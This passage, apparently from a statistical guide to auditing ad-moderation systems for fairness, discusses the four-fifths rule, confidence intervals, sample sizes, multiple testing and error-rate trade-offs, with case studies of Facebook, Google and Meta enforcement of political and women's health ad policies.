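| 0 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 0.62 | 1.4 | 19.1 points | 2.2 |

The classifier and the ads are the same in every row, yet the impact ratio passes at the two lenient thresholds and fails at the two strict ones. The rejection ratio is highest where the impact ratio looks best. The odds ratio changes least, but it is hard to explain to non-statisticians. The third row's odds ratio of 2.2 could be read to mean that B's ads are more than twice as likely to be rejected, when the rejection rates are 50% for B and 31% for A. The risk difference is the easiest to translate into harm, since 4.4 points means 44 extra rejections per 1,000 ads, but on its own it does not show that B's rate is almost three times A's.

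A platform that fails the four-fifths rule can therefore pass by rejecting fewer ads from everyone, even if this lets through more scams and leaves the difference in scores unchanged. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim (2024) raise the same concern about hiring software, where a developer can choose a cut-off score that equalises selection rates while the rankings still favour one group.

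They also compare a selective employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with a lenient one that hires 90% and 73%. The selective employer fails the rule with a ratio of 0.75 and a gap of half a percentage point, while the lenient one passes with a ratio of 0.81 and a gap of 17 points. Ad enforcement usually resembles the lenient employer because approval is common, and ad delivery resembles the selective one because most eligible users never see a given ad. An auditor who used 0.80 for both would therefore allow much larger percentage-point gaps in enforcement than in delivery.

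All of these measures also require the number of ads each group submitted, which a list of rejected ads does not include. In another of Thomas's examples, the same rejections give an impact ratio of 0.30 if each group had 100 applicants and 0.93 if each had 1,000.

### An audit of Facebook and Google in 2018

One published audit provides approval and rejection counts from real platforms. In 2018 Google and Facebook (now Meta) began to require US election advertisers to confirm their identity. Facebook also required this for ads about "issues of national importance", although federal regulators had not restricted issue ads because they are so hard to define. Reports followed that Facebook had mistakenly demanded authorisation for Bush's Beans, a food brand that shares its name with two presidents, and blocked ads for LGBTQ gatherings and veterans' websites.

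Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021), in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, tested how often the companies stopped ordinary ads by mistake. The companies' public ad archives could not answer this, because they listed only ads that the companies had labelled as political. The researchers therefore wrote software to generate ads of three kinds, none of them about an election:

- albums by musicians who shared a surname with a candidate in that autumn's elections
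- national parks, with a line urging people to visit before climate change destroyed them
- local Veterans Day parades, with a line about respecting the military or remembering the troops

Seven testers, all US citizens, submitted 477 of these ads between 17 September and 10 October 2018. Some used American internet connections and bank accounts, while others used foreign ones and paid in Canadian dollars or British pounds. Each ad had a budget of one dollar or pound a day for two days. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and aimed to detect gaps of at least five percentage points, which they thought nobody could dismiss as trivial.

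Google rejected none of 239 ads. Facebook rejected 10 of 238, or 4.2%, citing its election policies. The researchers appealed two of the rejections to check that the ads were allowed, and Facebook reversed both.

| Ads published by Facebook | Testers with US accounts | Testers with foreign accounts | All testers | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National parks | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 33 of 40 | 17.5% |
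| Veterans Day parades | 19 of 21 | 20 of 20 | 39 of 41 | 4.9% |
| Albums | 78 of 79 | 78 of 78 | 156 of 157 | 0.6% |

Facebook published 72 of the 81 civic ads for parks and parades (89%) and 156 of the 157 album ads (99%). Its rejection rate for the civic ads was about 17 times as high. Matias and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.005, which means that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200 audits. Yet the impact ratio is 0.89, so Facebook passes the four-fifths rule. Comparing only the park ads with the album ads gives a ratio of 0.83, which also passes.

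Types of ads are not protected groups, so these figures are not evidence of unlawful discrimination. But the same arithmetic would apply if the rows were groups of advertisers. A platform could wrongly reject one in nine ads from one religious community and almost none from another without violating the rule.

The rule also cannot distinguish accurate review from no review. Google's record gives an impact ratio of 1.00 for any two types of ad, but Matias and colleagues could not tell whether Google had judged the ads correctly or was not enforcing its policy. They did not submit real campaign ads to find out, partly because US law bars nonprofit organisations, including their universities, from taking part in election campaigns.

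These older results do not describe either platform today. In 2019, Facebook changed its rules to accommodate government advertisers, and both companies now use newer AI models for review. The audit also covered only three kinds of ads with tiny budgets, so the 4.2% is not an estimate of Facebook's overall error rate.

### Small samples

Among testers with US accounts, Facebook published 75% of the park ads and 90% of the parade ads. The impact ratio is 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. If Facebook had rejected one more park ad, the ratio would have been 0.77 and failed. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.24 for the actual result and 0.13 with the extra rejection, so a court using the usual 5% threshold would not find a significant disparity in either case.

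A confidence interval makes this uncertainty visible. It is a range calculated so that, over many repeated audits, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. If a platform approves *a* of *n₁* ads from one group and *b* of *n₂* from another, the usual approximation works with the natural logarithm (ln) of the ratio:

ln(impact ratio) ± 1.96 × √( 1/*a* − 1/*n₁* + 1/*b* − 1/*n₂* )

For the 20 park ads and 21 parade ads, this gives an interval from 0.62 to 1.11. The true ratio could therefore be far below the 0.80 cut-off, or above 1, which would mean Facebook favoured the park ads. For all 81 park and parade ads against the 157 albums, the interval is 0.83 to 0.97, entirely above the cut-off, so sampling error does not explain Facebook's pass on that comparison. More ads would not have changed the result, because the rule was measuring the wrong rate.

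The next table shows how often a fair system would fail the rule by chance. It assumes that a platform has the same true rejection rate for two groups and that the auditor submits 20 ads from each.

| True rejection rate for both groups | Chance that the impact ratio falls below 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 4% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 46% |

When a platform rejects few ads, the four-fifths rule applied to approval rates produces few false alarms, but it also misses most real disparities. In an audit of 20 ads per group, a platform that rejected 4% of one group's ads and 12% of the other's would fail only about 7% of the time. A larger audit would make failure even less likely, since the true impact ratio is 0.92, above the 0.8 threshold. Comparing rejection rates instead produces too many false alarms. With the same 20 ads per group, a fair system that rejects 4% of ads would exceed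 the 1.25 limit about 65% of the time, because almost any difference in the number of rejections is enough.

Researchers found similar weaknesses soon after the agencies issued the rule. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* (1979) showed that fair employers would often fail and unfair ones would often pass. A companion paper, *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, showed how to calculate the exact chance of each mistake when an employer fills a fixed number of places. In *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact* (2006), Roth, Bobko and Switzer simulated two-stage hiring from groups with identical characteristics and urged caution in using the rule.

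### How many ads an audit needs

An auditor should choose the sample size by deciding which gap would matter and how reliably the audit should detect it. The chance of detecting a real gap is called power, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two true rejection rates *p₁* and *p₂* and a 5% significance threshold, the number of ads needed from each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( *p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*) ) ÷ ( *p₁* − *p₂* )²

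The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To distinguish a 4% rejection rate from an 8% one:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 550

The auditor therefore needs about 550 ads per group, or 1,100 in all. Seven people working at the pace of the 2018 audit would take about eight weeks to submit them. Raghavan and Kim point out that a gap of a given size is harder to detect when the rates are near 50%. Distinguishing 48% from 52% would take about 2,450 ads per group.

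These figures assume that each ad is a separate piece of evidence, which is often untrue. A platform may distrust an advertiser's account and reject everything it submits. If each account submits *m* ads and the decisions on any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the auditor has to multiply the sample by:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With ten ads per account and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, which raises the requirement from 550 to about 2,000 ads per group. The 2018 audit is open to this objection, since only six people placed all 238 Facebook ads. Boston's police department raised a similar objection in court, arguing that its yearly tests covered many of the same people. The First Circuit replied that proving such an effect would be complex and that the department had barely tried.

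Submitting the same ad again may add no information. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, note that a pricing algorithm usually returns the same price every time it receives the same customer profile. A fixed ad classifier might likewise return the same score for the same ad, so 100 identical submissions would amount to one observation. The auditor's uncertainty comes from the choice of ads, so an audit needs many different ads and accounts.

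A platform auditing its own records has so many ads that almost any gap will be statistically significant, so it has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

### Testing many groups at once

A full audit would compare many groups, perhaps under each advertising policy, and every extra comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a fair system has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The four-fifths rule has a similar problem because it compares every group with whichever group does best in the sample. If a platform rejects 10% of every group's ads and the auditor submits 20 ads from each group, the chance of a false alarm rises from 4% with two groups to 18% with five.

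Pooling the data avoids some false alarms but can hide a real problem. Suppose two groups each submit 900 ordinary ads and 100 health ads. The platform rejects 2% of the ordinary ads from both groups, but 20% of one group's health ads and 40% of the other's. The impact ratio is 0.98 overall but 0.75 for health ads alone.

This happened in hiring, with software from pymetrics, the company behind Audit-AI. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications that the company had scored for 156 employers. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They flagged a position if its impact ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically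 significant. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, they flagged 136, or 17.6%.

They also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard remedy for multiple testing. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with twice that, and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value within its limit and flags that result and every one ranked before it. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.031, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the auditor flags two results instead of the four below 0.05. Under suitable conditions, the correction keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results at or below 5%.

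The correction reduced the share of positions flagged for Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%, and for Hispanic applicants from 6.1% to 0.8%. Most of the flags for Black applicants remained, but most of those for Hispanic applicants could have been due to chance.

In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate when they make decisions, only one of 34 comparisons had an impact ratio below 0.80, while significance tests with a correction flagged four, including that one. In the comparison both methods flagged, a model called Sonnet selected 50.0% of job candidates with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.77. The benchmark used only 24 invented profiles, so its results cannot establish how the model would treat real applicants.

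The groups easiest to overlook are often small, such as older Hispanic women who advertise health services. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes a test that adapts to group size. For small groups, where the usual approximations are unreliable, it uses Bayesian estimates, which give a range of plausible values. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) tests many overlapping subgroups together and flags those whose disparity exceeds a set tolerance, which is five percentage points in one of its examples.

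### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

Matias and colleagues found no evidence of political bias. Facebook rejected seven of the 119 ads that it might have mistaken for left-leaning and three of the 119 that it might have mistaken for right-leaning, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison was imperfect because the park ads all leaned left and the parade ads all leaned right. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rejection rates is also wide, from 0.6 to 8.8, so Facebook might have treated both sides equally or rejected left-leaning ads eight times as often. The researchers warn against treating such a result as proof of no difference.

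A significance test assumes there is no disparity unless the data provide strong evidence of one. A company that wants to pass therefore benefits from a small sample. An audit of five ads per group, for example, would rarely find a significant difference.

Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption. Drug regulators use it to decide whether a generic medicine is close enough to the original. The auditor first sets a tolerance, then assumes that the disparity exceeds it until the data show otherwise. Huang and Hooker propose this for audits of prices, with three possible verdicts:

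- **Pass:** the whole confidence interval is within the tolerance.
- **Fail:** the whole interval is outside it.
- **Insufficient information:** the interval crosses the boundary, so the auditor should collect more data.

An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of wrongly passing a system uses a 90% confidence interval. A tolerance of 0.80 means the ratio may be anywhere from 0.80 to 1.25, so its natural logarithm must be within 0.223 of zero. Huang and Hooker used this band, together with a limit on the price gap in dollars, to test insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois. All 34 failed because drivers in mostly nonwhite areas paid $34 to $158 more a year than drivers in white areas with similar risks.

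Applied to Facebook's 2018 decisions, the same method gives these results, using the approximate formula for the intervals:

| Comparison | Impact ratio, 90% interval | Verdict | Rejection ratio, 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and parade ads against albums | 0.84 to 0.96 | Pass | 3.1 to 97 | Fail |
| Left-leaning against right-leaning ads | 0.92 to 1.01 | Pass | 0.8 to 7.1 | Insufficient information |
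| Park against parade ads, US accounts | 0.65 to 1.06 | Insufficient information | 0.7 to 9.4 | Insufficient information |

Equivalence testing stops a company from passing merely because the sample was small, but it does not correct a poor choice of measure. In the first row, the same ads pass on approvals and fail on rejections, both with statistical confidence.

Showing that a platform passes the rule would also take far more data for rejections than for approvals. If a platform's true rejection rate were 4% for both groups, an auditor could pass it on approvals with a few dozen ads per group, but would need roughly 8,000 per group for an 80% chance of correctly passing it on rejections. Few outsiders could submit that many ads, so testing rejections is realistic mainly for platforms or for regulators with access to platform records.

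An audit also needs a rule for inconclusive evidence. Huang and Hooker require the company to show that its system is within the tolerance. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish two tasks that call for different rules. An auditor who certifies a violation, perhaps to justify a fine, should have strong evidence that the disparity exceeds the tolerance. An auditor screening for early signs of trouble should accept more false alarms to miss fewer real problems.

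Facebook's record falls between the two. It rejected park and parade ads 10.5 percentage points more often than album ads, and the ordinary one-sided 95% lower bound on the true gap is 4.6 points. If the tolerance were the five points that Matias and colleagues aimed to detect, a screening audit would flag Facebook, but an auditor could not certify a violation because the lower bound is just under five points.

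An ordinary test's 5% error rate holds only if the auditor fixes the number of ads in advance. An auditor who instead keeps submitting ads, checks after each one and stops at the first significant result will raise many more false alarms. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops tolerance-based tests for auditors who collect results one at a time and can make only a limited number of queries. Matias and colleagues had suggested a similar approach to reduce the number of ads that volunteers must place.

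## Does unequal rejection mean unequal error?

Advertisers who follow the policy want to know how often the platform mistakenly rejects compliant ads. An auditor can't work this out from approval or rejection rates, however many ads they collect, because those rates also depend on what share of ads break the policy. If one group's ads break it more often, an accurate reviewer will reject a larger share of that group's ads.

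### Two kinds of mistake

A wrongful rejection is the rejection of an ad that complies with the policy. A missed violation is the approval of an ad that breaks it. For each group:

wrongful rejection rate = compliant ads rejected ÷ all compliant ads

missed violation rate = violating ads approved ÷ all violating ads

Statisticians call these the false positive rate and the false negative rate. They call the share of a group's ads that break the policy its base rate. If *v* is the base rate, *w* the wrongful rejection rate and *m* the missed violation rate, then:

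approval rate = (1 − *v*) × (1 − *w*) + *v* × *m*

The first term counts compliant ads that the platform approves, and the second counts violations that slip through.

On one hypothetical platform, group B breaks the policy six times as often as group A, but review is equally accurate for both. On another, the groups break the policy equally often, but the platform is ten times as likely to reject a compliant ad from group B as one from group A.

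| | First platform, A | First platform, B | Second platform, A | Second platform, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads that break the policy | 5% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrongful rejection rate | 2% | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| Missed violation rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ads approved | 93.6% | 71.6% | 90.1% | 82.0% |
| Impact ratio of B | | 0.76 | | 0.91 |

The first platform fails the four-fifths rule and the second passes, even though the second wrongly rejects 90 of every 1,000 ads from group B and nine of every 1,000 from group A.

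Dividing rejection rates instead does not solve the problem. The second platform now fails because its rejection ratio of 1.8 is above the limit of 1.25, but the first platform's ratio is 4.4, so the even-handed system looks much worse.

More accurate review can also lower the impact ratio. A reviewer who made no mistakes on the first platform would approve 95% of A's ads and 70% of B's, for a ratio of 0.74. If the platform instead missed half of each group's violations, the ratio would rise to 0.87 and the platform would pass. Violation rates as far apart as 5% and 30% seem unlikely across all of a platform's ads, but they could occur within a single product category.

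The four-fifths rule can miss unequal error even when an auditor applies it only to compliant ads. On the second platform, the approval rates for those ads are 90% and 99%, a ratio of 0.91, which passes again. An auditor has to compare the rates of wrongful rejection, as a ratio or a difference.

### Why the measures of error conflict

A third measure of accuracy is precision, or positive predictive value, which is the share of rejections that are correct. On the first platform, about 30% of A's rejections are mistakes, compared with 5% of B's. A rejected advertiser in group A therefore has a much better reason to appeal than one in group B, even though both error rates are the same for the two groups.

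Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why. In a group with base rate *v*, correct rejections make up *v* × (1 − *m*) of all ads, and wrongful ones make up (1 − *v*) × *w*. If *q* is the precision, the wrongful rejections divided by the correct ones must equal (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*. Rearranging gives:

*w* = ( *v* ÷ (1 − *v*) ) × ( (1 − *q*) ÷ *q* ) × (1 − *m*)

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and the same missed violation rate, their wrongful rejection rates must differ. Suppose that in each group, 90% of the first platform's rejections were correct and it still missed 10% of violations. It would then wrongly reject 0.5% of A's compliant ads and 4.3% of B's.

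The formula settled part of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk score. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk score was about equally likely to be right for either race. Both findings were correct. In the Florida county studied, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision could not also have equal error rates.

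Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone chooses a threshold. Applied to an ad classifier, their three conditions are:

- **Calibration:** among ads that score 0.30, about 30% break the policy, in each group.
- **Balance for violations:** ads that break the policy have the same average score in each group.
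- **Balance for compliant ads:** ads that comply have the same average score in each group.

Each condition has a practical purpose. Without calibration, for instance, a human reviewer has a reason to treat two ads with the same score differently depending on who placed them.

A few lines of algebra show the conflict. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let *x* be the average score of the ads that break the policy and *y* the average score of those that comply. Then:

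*v* × *x* + (1 − *v*) × *y* = *v*

so *y* = ( *v* ÷ (1 − *v*) ) × (1 − *x*)

If *x* is the same for two groups and *v* is not, *y* must differ unless *x* = 1. In that case *y* is zero for both groups and the classifier is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore conclude that all three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" uses advertising as one of its examples, though the example concerns ad delivery rather than enforcement. A platform's estimate of how likely someone is to click should mean the same thing for men and women. Among people who want to see the ad, men and women should get the same average estimate, and likewise among people who don't. If the share who want to see the ad differs between men and women, imperfect estimates cannot meet all three conditions.

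The conflict is small when base rates are close. If 9% of one group's ads and 10% of another's break the policy, a platform that has 90% precision and misses 10% of violations in both groups will wrongly reject 0.99% of compliant ads from the first group and 1.11% from the second. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

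A regulator who wants one pass mark has to decide which measure it applies to. Wrongful rejections matter most to honest advertisers, and missed violations matter most to the people who see scams. Precision matters to anyone deciding how much to trust a rejection. If the regulator applied 0.80 to every measure, the first platform would fail on precision, with a ratio of 0.74, even though its error rates are identical for both groups, so the regulator would still have to choose. For a complaint that a platform discriminates against advertisers, the wrongful rejection rate is the best starting point.

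Equalising both precision and false positive rates can also raise the false negative rate. Chouldechova calculated that keeping COMPAS's precision equal and lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to the white rate would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. She suggests that accepting unequal precision may be better, and that setting a different cut-off for each group is one way to equalise the error rates. A US ad platform that set cut-offs by race would risk a claim of disparate treatment, so it would have to look for a more accurate classifier instead.

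### When equal error is misleading

Error rates measure how accurately a platform applies its policy, so they can't show whether the policy itself is justified. Suppose group B on the first platform consists of firms that sell women's health products, and 30% of their ads break the policy only because it bans words they need to describe what they sell. The platform applies the ban accurately, so an audit of error rates would find nothing wrong. The impact ratio of 0.76 would at least prompt someone to ask why the ban exists.

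Disparate impact law was designed for this situation. Duke Power could have scored every aptitude test correctly and still lost, because the problem was the requirement to pass. So the first platform's failing ratio could be a valid warning that its policy is unjustified, or it could mean that group B submits more scams. An auditor has to examine the policy and the ads to find out which.

The labels can be biased too, especially if the auditor relies on the platform's past decisions to determine which ads comply. The second platform, for example, wrongly rejects 90 of group B's 900 compliant ads. If its human reviewers share the classifier's bias and label those 90 ads as violations, group B will appear to have only 810 compliant ads, none of them rejected. Its measured wrongful rejection rate will be 0%, while group A's will still be 1%, and the auditor would conclude that the platform slightly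 favours group B.

Chouldechova warns of the same problem in criminal justice. Police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the national figures Chouldechova cites, so some people recorded as law-abiding did reoffend. If police catch members of one group more often, comparing error rates by race can mislead.

Independent reviewers who judge ads blind can reduce this risk, but they have to check approved ads as well as rejected ones. Suppose a platform approved 9,000 of a group's ads and rejected 1,000, and the reviewers check 200 of each. They find that 40 of the rejected ads comply and four of the approved ads break the policy. Scaling up gives:

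| | Comply | Break the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rejected ads | 200 | 800 |
| 9,000 approved ads | 8,820 | 180 |

The wrongful rejection rate is 200 ÷ 9,020, or 2.2%, and the missed violation rate is 180 ÷ 980, or 18%. The second estimate depends heavily on the four violations the reviewers found among the approved ads. If they had found eight, it would have been 31%. An auditor who wants to compare missed violations across groups therefore has to check many more approved ads.

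Careful reviewers may still disagree about what the policy means. *Mapping Compliance* (2025), which examines European rules on political content, gives an example of a false positive in which a platform labels a building company's ad political. That case is easy, but many are not. EDMO (2025), a European network that studies disinformation, has compared the separate definitions of a political ad used by EU law, Google and Meta. An auditor has to choose a definition before counting errors.

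### Facebook's political ads in 2020 and 2021

*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) is the largest published attempt to measure both kinds of error, and it used Facebook's own definition of a political ad. It covers 33.8 million ads collected from 215,030 pages between July 2020 and February 2021. Every page had run at least one ad that the advertiser or Facebook had marked as political. The results describe an earlier system, because Meta has since changed its review models and, in Europe, its policy.

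At the time, Facebook generally allowed political ads in the countries studied, although it temporarily banned them in the US after the November 2020 election. Advertisers had to declare their political ads and disclose who paid for them. If Facebook decided that a running ad was political and undeclared, it removed the ad. It removed 72,678 of the ads for this reason within 14 days of their first appearance.

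To find wrongful takedowns, three of the researchers labelled a random sample of 300 of these ads from US advertisers, following Facebook's definition of a political ad as closely as they could. They judged 166 (55%) not political and 65 (22%) political, and could not agree on the other 69. The share of mistakes is therefore between 55% and 78%, depending on how one counts the disputed ads. Of the 166 wrongly detected ads, 73 were for ordinary products or services, 24 concerned COVID-19 and 18 concerned health. Only six seemed to have been detected because of a misleading word, such as the shop name "Mayors".

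The 55% figure concerns precision. It is the share of takedowns that were mistaken, not the share of non-political ads that Facebook took down. If the US share held worldwide, about 40,000 takedowns were wrong, compared with some 29.6 million ads that neither Facebook nor the advertiser had marked as political, for a wrongful rejection rate of roughly 0.14%. A platform can be wrong in most of its takedowns and still leave nearly every compliant ad alone, because compliant ads far outnumber takedowns.

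The researchers used a different method to find missed violations. Facebook required politicians, parties and similar advertisers to declare all their ads, so any undeclared ad from their pages broke the policy, regardless of its content. The team identified these pages from election registers, curated lists and the categories that pages chose for themselves, then checked some of the lists by hand. Facebook detected 6,010 of the 122,973 undeclared ads that these pages ran and missed the other 116,963.

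Le Pochat and colleagues report that Facebook missed 0.85% of political ads in the US, but between 30% and 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia. These percentages are shares of all the pages' political ads, including those that advertisers had properly declared and Facebook had no need to detect. Counting only undeclared ads changes the comparison:

| Clearly political pages | Undeclared ads | Detected by Facebook | Share detected |
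|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,356 | 416 | 3.7% |
| All other countries | 111,617 | 5,594 | 5.0% |

On this measure, Facebook did slightly worse in the US than in the other countries combined. American users saw a smaller share of undeclared political ads mainly because American advertisers declared more of theirs. That share is a legitimate measure of what users are exposed to, but an enforcement audit needs the missed violation rate, which measures how well Facebook detects violations.

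Neither measure includes ads that Facebook rejected before they ran, because those never enter its public Ad Library. Facebook may have caught many more violations at that stage, and the share it caught may have varied by country. The design also cannot show whether Facebook treated protected groups differently, because it compares countries and types of page. The sample of wrongful takedowns is American and small. Even if the researchers had known every advertiser's race, 300 ads would have been too few to compare many groups.

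Later work in Europe produced similar error figures. *Beyond the Guidelines* (Bouchaud and Liénard, 2024) used data on ads in 16 countries that Meta had to provide under the EU's Digital Services Act. More than 60% of the ads Meta had moderated as political did not fit its guidelines, and Meta had moderated only an estimated 7.7% of undeclared political ads.

### The European bans on political ads

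Meta and Google stopped accepting political ads in the EU in the autumn of 2025, just before a new EU regulation on political advertising took effect. Meta's ban also covers ads on social issues. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) attributes the decision to operational challenges and legal uncertainty. Advertisers can no longer make a political ad acceptable by declaring it, so every political ad that runs on these platforms in the EU is now a missed violation.

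In January 2026, 14 candidates from Fidesz, then Hungary's ruling party, placed 181 ads on Facebook, and Meta removed 19 of them as political. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban* attributes these figures to the Hungarian research group Political Capital. They suggest that Meta missed about 90% of the violations of its political ad ban. But the sample covers candidates from only one party, so it can't show whether Meta was stricter with the opposition.

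In another Hungarian case, the result depends heavily on when an auditor checks. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap Hungary 2026* (2026) reports that a Facebook page called Kutyakalandok ran 121 ads for five AI-generated videos between 20 February and 10 April 2026. Meta classified all 121 as political. An auditor who looked only at the final classifications would find no missed violations, even though the page had advertised for seven weeks before the election.

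A study of Cyprus's parliamentary election in May 2026 used a broader sample. The Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory (MedDMO) searched the platforms' ad libraries for the names of parties and all 753 candidates. Carolan (2026), in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*, describes what it found:

| Platform | Political ads found | Removals before MedDMO met the company |
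|---|---|---|
| Meta | At least 2,457 | Under 1% of ads while active |
| TikTok | 887, from 67 advertisers | One in 220 days |
| Google | 15, from one advertiser | Not reported |

After MedDMO raised the ads with the companies through an EU election scheme, 687 takedown notices appeared on Meta within 30 hours, and TikTok removed 631 ads within five days. The companies could evidently identify the ads as violations once someone pointed them out. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reports that Meta also rejects politicians' ads in Ireland when it learns of them.

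Meta's and Google's results may differ because the companies check different things. The researchers found that Meta seemed to judge each ad's content without checking whether the buyer was a candidate, and one candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. Google verifies the advertiser's identity. Le Pochat and colleagues had already noted that if Facebook detected every ad from a known political page, it could eliminate the missed violations they counted. Google's low figure may also partly reflect poorer records. Liberties, a European civil liberties group that monitored the Hungarian campaign, says Google removed its political ad archive and deletes terminated ads, which makes its enforcement harder to audit.

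The Cypriot sample covers every party, but fewer than 25 of its 2,457 Meta ads came down while they were active, too few to show whether enforcement was uneven across 15 parties. A search of ad libraries also leaves out political ads that Meta rejected on submission, so the figures do not mean that Meta missed 99% of violations. Nor can the search measure wrongful rejections, because a shop's ad that Meta mistook for a political one and rejected on submission would not appear in the results.

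The four-fifths rule would give odd results here. If all of a party's ads are political, its approval rate equals its missed violation rate, and the "favourable outcome" is escaping the ban. The party with the low impact ratio would be the one whose ads the platform correctly rejects more often.

Even a perfectly enforced ban on political ads would affect parties unequally. Parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on ads in the three months before Germany's 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of political ad spending on the major platforms, and the Greens spent about ten times as much, according to Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026). The ban therefore took much more advertising away from the Greens than from the AfD, without any error by the platforms. Whether that is unfair depends on the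 justification for the ban, which can't be judged from error rates.

### Women's health ads

Companies that sell products for menopause, pelvic pain or fertility have complained for years that Meta rejects their ads as adult content. Their complaint is closer to a discrimination claim than the dispute over political ads is, because the products are mostly for women and most of the companies' founders are women.

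The best-known evidence comes from the Center for Intimacy Justice, a US nonprofit that studied 60 such companies with Origin, a physiotherapy start-up. Campaign Asia reported that Facebook had rejected ads from all 60. Of the 42 companies that answered a survey, half had lost their accounts at least temporarily, according to Marketing Brew (2022). Facebook most often cited its policy on adult products and services when it rejected the ads.

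These figures show that the problem was widespread among the companies, but not how often Facebook made mistakes. A company that submits many ads is likely to have at least one rejected. If a platform rejects 4% of ads at random, a company that submits 100 has a 98% chance of at least one rejection, and about 59 of 60 such companies would report one. To measure Facebook's error rate, the study would need the total number of ads each company submitted and an independent judgement of how many complied. It also had no comparison group of companies that sell men's health products, so it cannot show that Facebook treated women's products worse.

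More recent evidence has similar gaps. CensHERship, a campaign against the censorship of women's health content on social media, surveyed women's health creators and found that 95% had experienced censorship in the past year. Creators who had been censored may have been more likely to respond, and "censorship" covers more than rejected ads. The Independent reported the result alongside examples of men's ads that Meta had allowed, including one for sperm tests that began running in July 2025 and one promising to help with erections. These ads offer a comparison, but they are a few examples chosen because Meta had let them run.

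The companies also complain of a double standard, beyond individual mistakes. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic describes evidence that Meta applies its policies differently to sexual health products for women and for people of underrepresented genders. If reviewers consistently treat sexual pleasure as "adult" when an ad addresses women and as "health" when it addresses men, labels based on their decisions will count the women's ads as violations. An audit using those labels could find equal error rates and miss the double standard.

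A better test would count every ad submitted by companies selling men's and women's products, and have independent reviewers judge them all by the same reading of the policy. Telling a 4% rejection rate from an 8% one would require 550 compliant ads per group, so if 30% of the ads break the policy, each group would have to submit nearly 800. The reviewers would also have to decide whether ads for a menopause treatment and an erection treatment are similar enough to deserve the same decision.

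## When are two submitted ads comparable?

A menopause treatment and an erection treatment are different products, so if a platform rejects an ad for one and approves an ad for the other, the sex of the customers may not be the reason. An auditor can get a cleaner comparison by writing the ads instead of collecting them, and changing only the group signal. A group signal is anything in or around an ad that points to a protected group, such as the owner's name, a photograph or the word "mosque". The auditor can then test whether changing the group signal causes the platform to treat the ad differently.

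### The causal question

Statisticians define such an effect using potential outcomes, which are the results that one case would have under each condition. Suppose ad *i* invites people to a free community dinner. The auditor writes one version that names a church as the venue and another that names a mosque. Let *R_i*(mosque) be 1 if the platform would reject the mosque version and 0 if it would approve it, and define *R_i*(church) in the same way. Then:

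effect of the signal on ad *i* = *R_i*(mosque) − *R_i*(church)

The effect is 1 if the platform would reject only the mosque version, −1 if it would reject only the church version, and 0 if it would treat them alike. The average effect over many ads is the rejection rate of the mosque versions minus that of the church versions.

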